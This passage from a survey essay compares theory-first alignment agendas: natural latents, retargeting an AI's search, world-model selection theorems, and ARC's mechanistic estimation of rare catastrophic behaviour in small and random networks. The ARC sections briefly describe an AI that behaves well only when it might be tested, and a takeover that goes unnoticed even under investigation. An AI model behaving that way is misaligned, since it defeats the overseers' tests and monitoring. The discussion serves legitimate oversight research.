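The left side is the uncertainty, in bits, that someone who knows Bob's latent still has about Alice's. On the right, ε_med measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain after seeing one set of observations. The bound requires only redundancy from Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell give an example with two batches of 1,000 flips, where Alice's variable is whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch and Bob's is the coin's bias. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first, so seeing only the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Alice's variable. The bias mediates exactly, so someone who knows it has at most about 0.12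 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, compared with 1 bit for the result of a single fair flip.

The theorem also applies when Alice has an old scientific theory and Bob has its replacement. If both theories make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and the new one fully explains how those parts are connected, any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the new theory's variables. Temperature, for instance, survived the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules rather than a fluid. This partly answers Soares's question about how an AI could keep maximizing diamond after learning new physics, but someone would still have to show that diamond is a natural latent over things that the AI and its developers predict in the same way.

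Exact natural latents do not always exist. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree 90% of the time. An exact natural latent would have to be something you could work out with certainty from either report alone, and it would have to explain why the stations usually agree. Because all four combinations of reports sometimes occur, only a constant meets the first condition, and a constant cannot explain the agreement.

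Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, not that anyone can do the translation. A large number determines its prime factors, but finding them may be practically impossible. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that much of the work of translation remains, and one of the open problems they list in *The Plan* is how minds represent natural latents. They also have no general account of the laws that relate these latent variables. For a gas, their mathematics might identify pressure, volume and temperature but not the equation that connects them.

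Critics have also pointed out that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into X₁ and X₂. The reply in *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions* is that the physical world has a strongly preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them, and a variable that mixed five distant patches of space would be pointless. This is persuasive for gases and coins but less helpful inside a neural network, where superposition would make individual neurons a poor way to divide it up.

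### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) suggests a direct way to use natural abstractions if researchers could find them inside an AI. They would find the AI's internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue and the process it uses to search for plans, then rewire that process to aim at the concept. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI has a usable version of the concept and plans with a general-purpose search process that can take different goals.

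This proposal is attractive because developers would set the AI's goal themselves rather than hope that training had produced the right one. They would still have to decide what the goal should be. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express in an AI's own concepts than "human values". He admits that the method is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* also warns that an AI may have only very fuzzy concepts of what we care about.

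Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that trained systems would contain such a search process. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and choosing which plans to consider would then matter more than comparing them. Retargeting the final comparison might therefore change little. Wentworth replied that good search methods can generate their own shortcuts. For example, someone solving a maze can first ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide to which way to go. The same trick works for any starting point and exit. He also argued that people have a search process that accepts very different goals, citing jobs a colleague had done, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.

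Shah came to accept that a trained system could have this kind of design, though he still expected real ones to be more specialized. Another reader made the same point about specialization using Stockfish. If its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible instead of winning, its tables of solved endgames and many of its heuristics for finding promising moves would be useless. Wentworth's examples do show that general search is possible, and a very capable AI would plausibly need some. But how much of a network's competence would survive a change of goal is an empirical question, and interpretability researchers are better placed than theorists to answer it.

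Retargeting also explains why this school has such high standards for interpretability. A partial list of features is of little use for retargeting unless it includes both the target and the search. Weaker tools can be useful in other safety schemes, as Shah pointed out. In a debate between two AIs, for instance, one could point to evidence that the other is thinking about making pathogens.

### What must a capable agent contain?

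Wentworth uses the term "selection theorems" for results showing that certain structures will appear in any system that does well enough at certain tasks. Such theorems would give interpretability researchers a reason to look for a particular structure before examining a network. The best-known candidates come from two Google DeepMind papers.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that knows what has changed in its environment and whose decisions do not affect that environment. The paper proves that if the agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a very large set of changes, then in almost all such environments its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what affects what. The reconstruction becomes exact as the agent's decisions become perfect.

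Richens and Everitt mix different changes and watch for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns a reward for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on. We turn the lamp's switch on with probability q, and otherwise force the lamp off. If turning on the switch lights the lamp with probability a, the lamp is on with probability qa, and a perfect agent will guess "on" whenever qa is more than ½. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.625, we can infer from its behavior that a = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. By combining many such switching points, they recover the whole model, including relations between things the agent cannot observe.

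Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents that act over many steps, in environments where they can observe everything. An agent receives goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, and it achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state, with an error of at most

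√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n is 51 and about 0.011 when n is 5,001. In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible goals, because its choice shows which is more likely to succeed. The bound does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can perform perfectly even though its choices give no information about these probabilities.

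They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals. This suggests the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, though the environment was tiny compared with what a language model deals with.

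Both theorems recover the world model from the agent's behaviour, not its activations, so neither identifies where in a network the model is. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the 2025 theorem. Someone could calculate the environment's probabilities from the table, but no particular part of it would be a model of the world. Richens and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method works without access to a network's internals, and they say explicitly that they have not proved that an agent uses its world model for planning. Wentworth, however, had asked for theorems about internal structure, and these theorems show the weaker result that the information must be present.

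Interpretability can sometimes supply what is missing. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations represented the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions that could not have come up in training. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning, because any system that responds consistently to these changes must already have something like a causal model. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring whether the network responded consistently instead of assuming that it would.

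Later work tries to relax the assumptions. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites an extension of the 2024 theorem to tasks where the agent's decisions affect its environment, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers selection theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

### Evidence from trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell think a good deal of evidence already supports the natural abstraction hypothesis. People can recognize many of the concepts inside neural networks, and networks trained separately often seem to learn similar representations. But nearly all of today's networks learn from human-made photographs, text and code, so they may be converging on a human view of the world rather than the only sensible one.

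The training method may be responsible too. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about a simple class of networks that only multiply and add. Standard training leads any two of these networks to the same representation, apart from a rotation, even if they differ in size and learn from different data. Wentworth wants this sort of theorem about the inside of a network. But most of the equally good solutions to the training problem do not have this property, so the convergence comes from the way training searches among them. An AI trained by another method might do just as well with quite different internals. The proof also suggests at least six ways the convergence could fail.

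Wentworth and Lorell's *The Plan* reports no test of natural latents on a trained network, and critics have asked for any evidence that the mathematics can identify the abstractions a real language model uses. In a convincing test, researchers would calculate from the training data which variables are natural latents, predict that networks of different designs will all represent them, and then examine the networks to check. The closest existing work, on how networks represent beliefs about hidden states, comes from a different theory.

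One obstacle to such a test has been mathematical. The theorem about Alice and Bob uses deterministic natural latents, which either set of observations determines exactly or almost exactly. Stochastic natural latents only require each set of observations to give about as much information about the latent as both sets together. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, explains that stochastic latents are relatively easy to find in data, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. The post also announced that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a fairly good deterministic one does too. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen set out to improve this result but found a fatal flaw in the proof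 after working through it for about 20 hours.

In August 2026, Lorell published a new proof in *Redux*, verified by the proof checker Lean, that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's. He had spent about a month producing the proof with language models. The bound is too loose to be much use in practice, since a stochastic error of 0.01 bits would allow a deterministic error of almost 18 bits. Readers using AI soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, which would allow slightly less than 1 bit in the same example. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is around 2. Another reader produced a version for any number of sets of observations, with a bound that depends on the number of sets.

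The result is correct, but nobody seems to understand yet why it is true. Lorell said he had not gone over the proof's internals carefully, and he is looking for a simpler proof that would explain more. One contributor, who had put a lot of computing into the problem, did not think the result was particularly important to the wider study of natural abstractions. Still, it makes the test on real networks easier to set up, and the lack of such a test is the biggest gap in the case for natural latents.

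### Soares's doubt

Soares was more enthusiastic about Wentworth's programme than about most of the others in his 2022 survey. He thought it was "trying to attack the actual problem", because it aimed to identify an AI's concepts in a way that would survive changes in how the AI understood the world. He called this the first step in working out how to point an AI at a particular goal.

But Soares also thought it probably rested on a false guess. He described Wentworth as betting that objective facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful, and that understanding this would let people understand even an alien mind's concepts. Soares thought at least the second part was wrong, but he gave no reasons, saying only that his doubts were on his list of things to write up. In his comment, Wentworth corrected Soares's description of how he spent his time but did not answer the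 doubts.

The 2025 theorem can be read as a partial answer. Under its assumptions, any concept of ours that is a natural latent must be a function of the alien mind's concepts, however strange they are. This matters for retargeting because people need to find one of their own concepts inside the AI. But the AI's concepts need not be functions of ours. An AI could have every natural concept we have and still do much of its thinking with others we lack. We might then be able to give it a goal but not follow its plans for achieving it.

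## The Alignment Research Center's standard of understanding

ARC's researchers want an algorithm that can work out from a network's structure how often the network will do something terrible, even if no one can follow the AI's plans. They judge an explanation by how much it helps with this kind of calculation, so unlike MIRI and the natural-abstractions researchers, they have a way to score it with a number.

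### Explanations as estimates

A network's loss measures how bad its answers are, and training reduces it. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post about a collection of tiny networks, equates explaining a trained network with estimating its loss mechanistically, which means deducing the estimate from the network's structure.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example, the logical circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is on half the time. Each bracket is on a quarter of the time, so a first guess is that the whole circuit is on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But x₂ appears in both brackets, so the circuit is on exactly when all three inputs are on, which happens 1/8 of the time. Both figures are mechanistic estimates, and the second is better because it accounts for structure that the first ignores. Trying a thousand random inputs would also give about 1/8, but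 would not show that x₂ appears in both brackets.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but in a personal account of the agenda, one ARC researcher gives a working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output over 2ⁿ possible inputs is 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested. Somebody relying on samples would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, because it still counts the untested inputs as averaging 0. A hundred identical results are usually excellent evidence, but an AI that behaves well whenever it might be under test would also produce a hundred good results. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of why exists, and an estimator given that explanation could return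 1.

### The matching sampling principle

The simpler way to grade an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. If a network's outputs have variance V, the average of N samples has an expected squared error of V/N, so reducing the typical error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least this well, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. For any network design M, there should be an estimator G. For any weights θ, there should be an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ. And for any tolerance ε, G should reason mechanistically, take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfy

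E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

Here E means an average, x is a random input, and c is a random context, which works like a question about the network. The right side is the expected error from 1/ε² samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network and must be at least as accurate as 10,000 samples.

The context prevents a trivial solution in which π contains the network's average output and G returns it. With the context, π would have to contain the answers to an enormous number of questions, and it is too short for that. The drawback is that the conjecture requires accuracy only on average over questions, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about one of them. ARC can't require accuracy on every question, because some questions could contain hard computing problems that no explanation of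 the network would help with.

The argument for the principle is that large surprises have reasons. Suppose a simple estimate implies that a circuit with 100 inputs is on half the time, but it is on 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too big to be chance, some structure must be responsible, such as a shared input, and an explanation can describe it. Alternatively, only ten of the inputs may matter, and the circuit may just happen to be on for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. This has no deeper reason, but an estimator given the fact that the other 90 inputs do nothing has time to check all 1,024.

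In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says it is very likely that everything computers do has a good explanation in this sense, since mathematicians and physicists nearly always explain surprising patterns eventually. He gives less than even odds that researchers can find explanations of networks without much more effort than it takes to train them. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

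ARC hopes to build up each explanation as the network trains, whereas interpretability researchers more often start with a finished network. The personal account justifies ARC's choice by pointing out that most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, examining them after training would be hopeless.

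### Three conditions of one in a million

ARC mainly wants mechanistic estimates for rare events. It imagines pairing an AI with a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not, and then training the AI to make catastrophes less likely. Suppose the detector goes off only when three conditions all hold, each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

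10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Waiting for the detector to go off would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each with about a million samples, or three million in total.

The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If a single cause made all three hold together, catastrophes would happen once in a million inputs, and a few million samples would probably reveal it. A weaker connection that raised the probability to one in a trillion would not show up in those samples, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a million. The hard part is learning enough about the network to justify multiplying the probabilities.

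Beating sampling is also easier than it sounds when events are this rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms. If an event has probability p, guessing zero gives a squared error of p², while N samples give an expected squared error of about p/N, so guessing zero is more accurate whenever N is less than 1/p. A useful estimate has to be accurate relative to p, or it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁸.

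### Counting coincidences

ARC's stricter way to grade an explanation is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence is left once you have the explanation. A result that had a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of happening counts as k bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads 20 times in a row counts as 20 bits. Finding that the coin has heads on both sides explains the run, leaving only the surprise of having such a coin. If one coin in 1,024 is two-headed, that surprise is 10 bits, so the explanation has halved the total.

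For a network, the total includes every surprising thing researchers have to check for the explanation, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy once they have explained it. ARC says it fully understands the network when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Training picks an unusual set of weights from a vast number of possibilities, so an explanation will contain some coincidences, but it shouldn't need more of them than training introduced.

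AlgZoo's smallest well-studied network shows how this works. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and ARC trained it to give the position of the second-largest, which in this case is just the smaller one. It has two neurons and 10 parameters. ARC also built a tidier version by hand. Both neurons start at 0, and on reading a number x they change as follows:

new h₁ = max(0, x − h₁ + h₂)

new h₂ = max(0, −x + h₁ − h₂)

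At the end, the first position scores h₁ − h₂, the second scores h₂ − h₁, and the higher score wins. The difference h₁ − h₂ equals x₀ after the first number, x₀, and x₁ − x₀ after the second number, x₁. The first position therefore wins exactly when the first number is smaller, so this version is always right.

The trained network's weights are less neat, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC showed that the difference between its two scores is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so there a₀ and a₁ need to be almost equal. They match to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore tilted by about 1/2¹² radians from the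 correct one, and the network errs only in the two thin wedges between the lines. Random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about

2 × (1/2¹²) / 2π = 1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/12,900

This takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The bits add up like this:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four that connect the neurons to each other is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
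| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to one part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost nothing about the accuracy is surprising after this, so the total stays at about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. But nobody measured that amount, and ten parameters stored as 32-bit numbers could hold up to 320 bits, so calling the network fully understood depends on a judgement about what training had to do.

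ARC got this result by checking the regions one at a time, but it would not accept this approach for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon contain more bits of surprise than the weights. Ruling out such explanations seems like a strength of surprise accounting, since a long list of cases with no pattern is closer to natural history than to an explanation.

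### The 432-parameter network

AlgZoo's 32-parameter network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, and ARC's hand-built version reaches 99.99%. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases, which made its estimate roughly as efficient as sampling. It thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller network.

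The next network ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and it finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. There are far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead. Two of the neurons turned out to form a circuit that is nearly isolated from the rest. After some rescaling, they change approximately like this:

new n₂ = max(0, n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = max(0, x − n₂ − n₄)

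| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Three more neurons build on this circuit. One gives the largest number so far minus the latest number. The other two do the same, but one ignores the second most recent number when finding the maximum, and the other ignores the third most recent. This helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn, and it is right 99% of the time.

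By ordinary standards this is good interpretability work. It derives what five neurons do from their weights, and it led to a more accurate network. This resembles Soares's wish for researchers to write programs by hand that do what trained networks do. But ARC calls the explanation incomplete. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, which makes them harder to read. The hand-built network has 22 neurons, and ARC hasn't matched most of the trained network's neurons to them. ARC also used approximations without tracking their errors, which matter more for the more complicated neurons. As a result, nobody can use the explanation to deduce that the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 85%.

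A laptop can answer that question in under a second by sampling 10,000 random sequences, with a standard error of √(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. ARC would still consider it a major research breakthrough to match by deduction what sampling achieves on this network.

ARC describes its analysis of these networks as relatively traditional mechanistic interpretability. Its verdict is therefore one of the few recorded cases of a theory-first group applying its own standard to interpretability methods, and the methods did not meet that standard on the 432-parameter network. ARC acknowledged earlier attempts to fully understand networks, such as those that do modular addition, but did not think anyone was close to fully understanding AlgZoo's networks. It also thought ambitious interpretability researchers had put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex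 networks, compared with partly understanding enormously complex ones.

### Readers' attempts

ARC challenged readers to find a mechanistic method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggested averaging a method's error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

One reader found that four of the neurons closely track a combination of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared, but said this was far from complete by ARC's standards. Another, Keane, found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy, which suggests that a full explanation can't ignore the neurons ARC had trouble reading. Keane also found that the pattern of active neurons is fairly stable after a large input. If you know the pattern, the network's remaining steps are linear and you can combine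 them into one. Keane was then asked to turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which meant deducing the correlations from the weights and not just observing them. Keane produced more analysis but wasn't sure it was what ARC wanted.

A reader of *Returning to ARC* made the much bolder claim of having calculated the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. The code is private, and the evidence is a summary by an AI model. The summary gives a calculated accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the figure from sampling. That is suspicious, because sampling would need about 180 billion runs to reduce its typical error to half a millionth. An exact match would be unsurprising if both figures came from the same runs and the method only sorted the network's mistakes into categories, but then it would not be a mechanistic estimate. The summary also doesn't compare the method's error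 with sampling's over many noisy copies of the network, so the challenge still seems open. Earlier in the discussion, someone replying on ARC's behalf said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC has done better with untrained networks, whose weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network without running it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

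The inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron in the first layer adds them up with different weights, so its total also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation σ that can be calculated from the weights. The neuron then replaces negative totals with zero, which gives it an average activation of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The next layer adds up many such activations, so the calculation must also include how they vary together. The next layer's totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and the method has to correct for this.

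The method does this with cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some maximum order K, from those of the layer before. Its answer is the first-order cumulants of the last layer.

Width helps because each neuron in a wide network adds up many weakly related activations, so the total roughly follows a bell curve. With n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, so when K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², compared with n/ε² for the best version of the algorithm. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε, and neurons that apply polynomial functions.

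Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on networks of width 256 with the more common max(0, z) neurons. Measured in arithmetic operations, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the K = 4 version did worse than sampling. The algorithm is often slower than sampling in actual running time, though ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the team made no serious attempt to optimize the code.

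The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would require, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical relative error under 30%. Sampling is nearly useless for events this rare, since 5,695 samples would usually contain none.

The new error analysis improved the basic algorithm ARC had described in 2022. It showed that cumulants involving the same neuron more than once needed special treatment, and that without the team's adjustments the error would stop shrinking with width. The error did stop shrinking when the researchers removed the adjustments. For wide random networks that aren't too deep, ARC has something close to principled understanding, because it can analyse new networks of this kind without studying each one from scratch. In a looser sense, however, there is nothing in these networks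 to understand, since they haven't learned to do anything.

Training creates structure that low-order cumulants can miss. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 at random, and x₃ = x₁ × x₂. Each variable has an average of zero, and any two are independent, so their covariances are also zero. An estimate based on those averages and covariances would put the chance that all three equal +1 at 1/8, but it is 1/4, and the difference shows up only in a third-order cumulant. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four. The algorithm can stop at a low order in a random network because higher-order cumulants matter less and less. After training, a particular high-order cumulant might matter a great deal, so the algorithm would need advice about which to track.

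ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update this advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the method has good guarantees only while the weights are random. According to the personal account, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of learned structure, and continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

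Depth is another problem. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic. Phase 1 used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. Its best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, the organizers switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's error depends on depth divided by width. The switch lowered that ratio from 1/8 to 1/64, the ratio in their successful four-layer tests.

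None of this refutes the matching sampling principle, which says that a good mechanistic method exists, even if no one has found it. Results on other random problems give the principle some support. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports roughly matching or beating sampling on problems such as counting the solutions to random logic puzzles, though ARC was further behind on a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. But these problems involve no learning either.

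### Compact proofs

Interpretability researchers have tried something similar on trained networks, using proofs instead of estimates. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues studied 151 small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) that they had trained to find the largest number in a short list. Each list had four numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists.

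The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is, running it on every list and counting the right answers, requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use the network's mechanism, which is roughly that it attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Researchers can then check the attention and the copying separately, without going through every combination. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding. They also found that explanations more faithful to the network gave better guarantees of its accuracy.

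This supports ARC's idea that understanding should save computation, and a person could follow the explanations. But the approach was limited by what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A trained network's weights never match the neat algorithm exactly, and the small differences have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to allow for all of them increasing the error. For instance, 100 differences of 0.01 could add up to 1 in the worst case, but if their signs are random, the total will typically be about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. These worst-case errors also compound through the network, until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

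A mechanistic estimate avoids this because it can treat unexplained differences as random. ARC's reason for preferring estimates to proofs already applies to small networks, and in a large language model the worst cases would presumably compound much further. But an estimate lacks the guarantee of a proof. If the differences all pushed the same way for some reason nobody had noticed, a proof would still hold, while the estimate would be wrong until someone found the reason and added it to the explanation.

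### Explanations nobody can read

ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, and it accepts that people might not understand them. It expects an explanation to be a formal object that could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. *AlgZoo* says ARC's approach is best described as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". A summary of Hilton's October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, instead presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

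One might object that a correct number isn't understanding. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess AI would look like. The reply was that the explanation should predict how often the AI wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games, and should help to find positions where the AI plays badly. But it would definitely not let you explain the rules of chess to a human. Nor would it ever include a statement that the AI wasn't trying to win. You would have to use it to estimate the AI's chance of winning, and the estimate would be lower in games where the AI wasn't trying.

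ARC's researchers would understand their estimator without being able to read its explanation of any particular network, much as meteorologists know the physics behind a computer's weather forecast and why the method should work, but can't follow every step. Errors are also easier to find in numbers than in readable explanations. ARC's account of the five neurons sounds like a good start on explaining the 432-parameter network, but having to produce a number showed how much was missing.

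The more serious problem is that a number measures only what somebody thought to measure. Transluce linked a model's mistake about 9.11 to dates and Bible verses, which suggested new tests, such as how the model compares 9.9 with 9.87. The model's error rate would not have suggested these tests. For takeover attempts, the reply in the chess discussion proposed asking how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated, but conceded that this would miss a takeover that people wouldn't notice even if they investigated.

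Another reader argued that a network's weights could not determine what to ask about, because whether an action is manipulation or a justified departure from instructions depends on what people wanted. ARC's plan does need a mathematically precise description of good behaviour to train towards. According to the personal account, this description is the most neglected part of the agenda, and ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

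## What interpretability researchers claim for their findings

Interpretability researchers have no shared standard for understanding comparable to those of MIRI, Wentworth and Lorell, or ARC. Some think that tracing a mechanism in a single network counts as understanding, as it would in biology. Others want to understand whole networks, while a growing number of researchers think this is impossible or unnecessary. Not all interpretability researchers claim to have the understanding that the theory-first groups say is missing.

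### Mechanisms without laws

Chris Olah, who did much to found the field, led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) is another researcher's account of his thinking, written after long discussions with him. Unlike many people in AI safety, Olah believed that very strong interpretability was possible. He imagined turning a network into readable code that would be faithful to the network, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. He thought researchers could produce this code with enough work, inspecting every neuron if necessary.

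Programmers can work on the Linux kernel without keeping all of it in their heads because other programmers divided it into parts with known jobs. Olah's hope depended on networks having such parts too. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues argued that they do. They proposed that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modeled these claims on the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. His claim that new cells form much as crystals do was badly wrong, but biologists still learned a lot from testing the theory.

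One of the circuits interpretability researchers have found helps an image network recognize dogs. The network detects dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then combines the two. This explanation predicts that cutting the connections from the left-facing detector would make the network worse at recognizing dogs that face left, but not dogs that face right.

Olah wanted much of machine learning to consist of gathering this kind of information, including catalogues of the circuits that appear in different networks. He hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study circuits and pathways in living things. Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, likewise told *MIT Technology Review* that this kind of analysis is biological and "not like math or physics".

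A theory-first researcher might take Batson's remark as an admission that interpretability lacks general laws, since mathematics and physics are the fields that have them. In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation deduces the thing to be explained from premises that include a general law. Newton's derivation of Kepler's pattern fits this account very well. The law must also be more than an accidental truth. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" qualifies, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" does not, even if it is true.

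Much of biology, however, explains things without deducing them from a universal law. For example, when a pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell, calcium flows in and makes small sacs release a chemical, which crosses a gap and attaches to receptors on the next cell. This explains how the signal crosses the gap and lets you predict what will happen if a drug blocks the receptors. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that neuroscientists and molecular biologists explain things by finding mechanisms, meaning parts and activities organized so that they regularly produce a certain result. They also distinguished complete accounts from sketches, which have gaps where nobody yet knows what a part is or does. On their view, ARC's partial account of its 432-parameter network would be a sketch of a mechanism, which is more than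 a list of observations.

This seems a good answer to the charge that interpretability is only natural history, but it doesn't establish that a mechanism found in one network will appear in another. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerve impulses travel by studying the giant nerve fibres of squid. Their explanation also applies to human nerves because squid and people inherited the same basic machinery from a common ancestor. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so if two of them contain the same circuit, the cause must be something in their data, design or training. Predicting when this will happen would take a theory of how those things shape a network.

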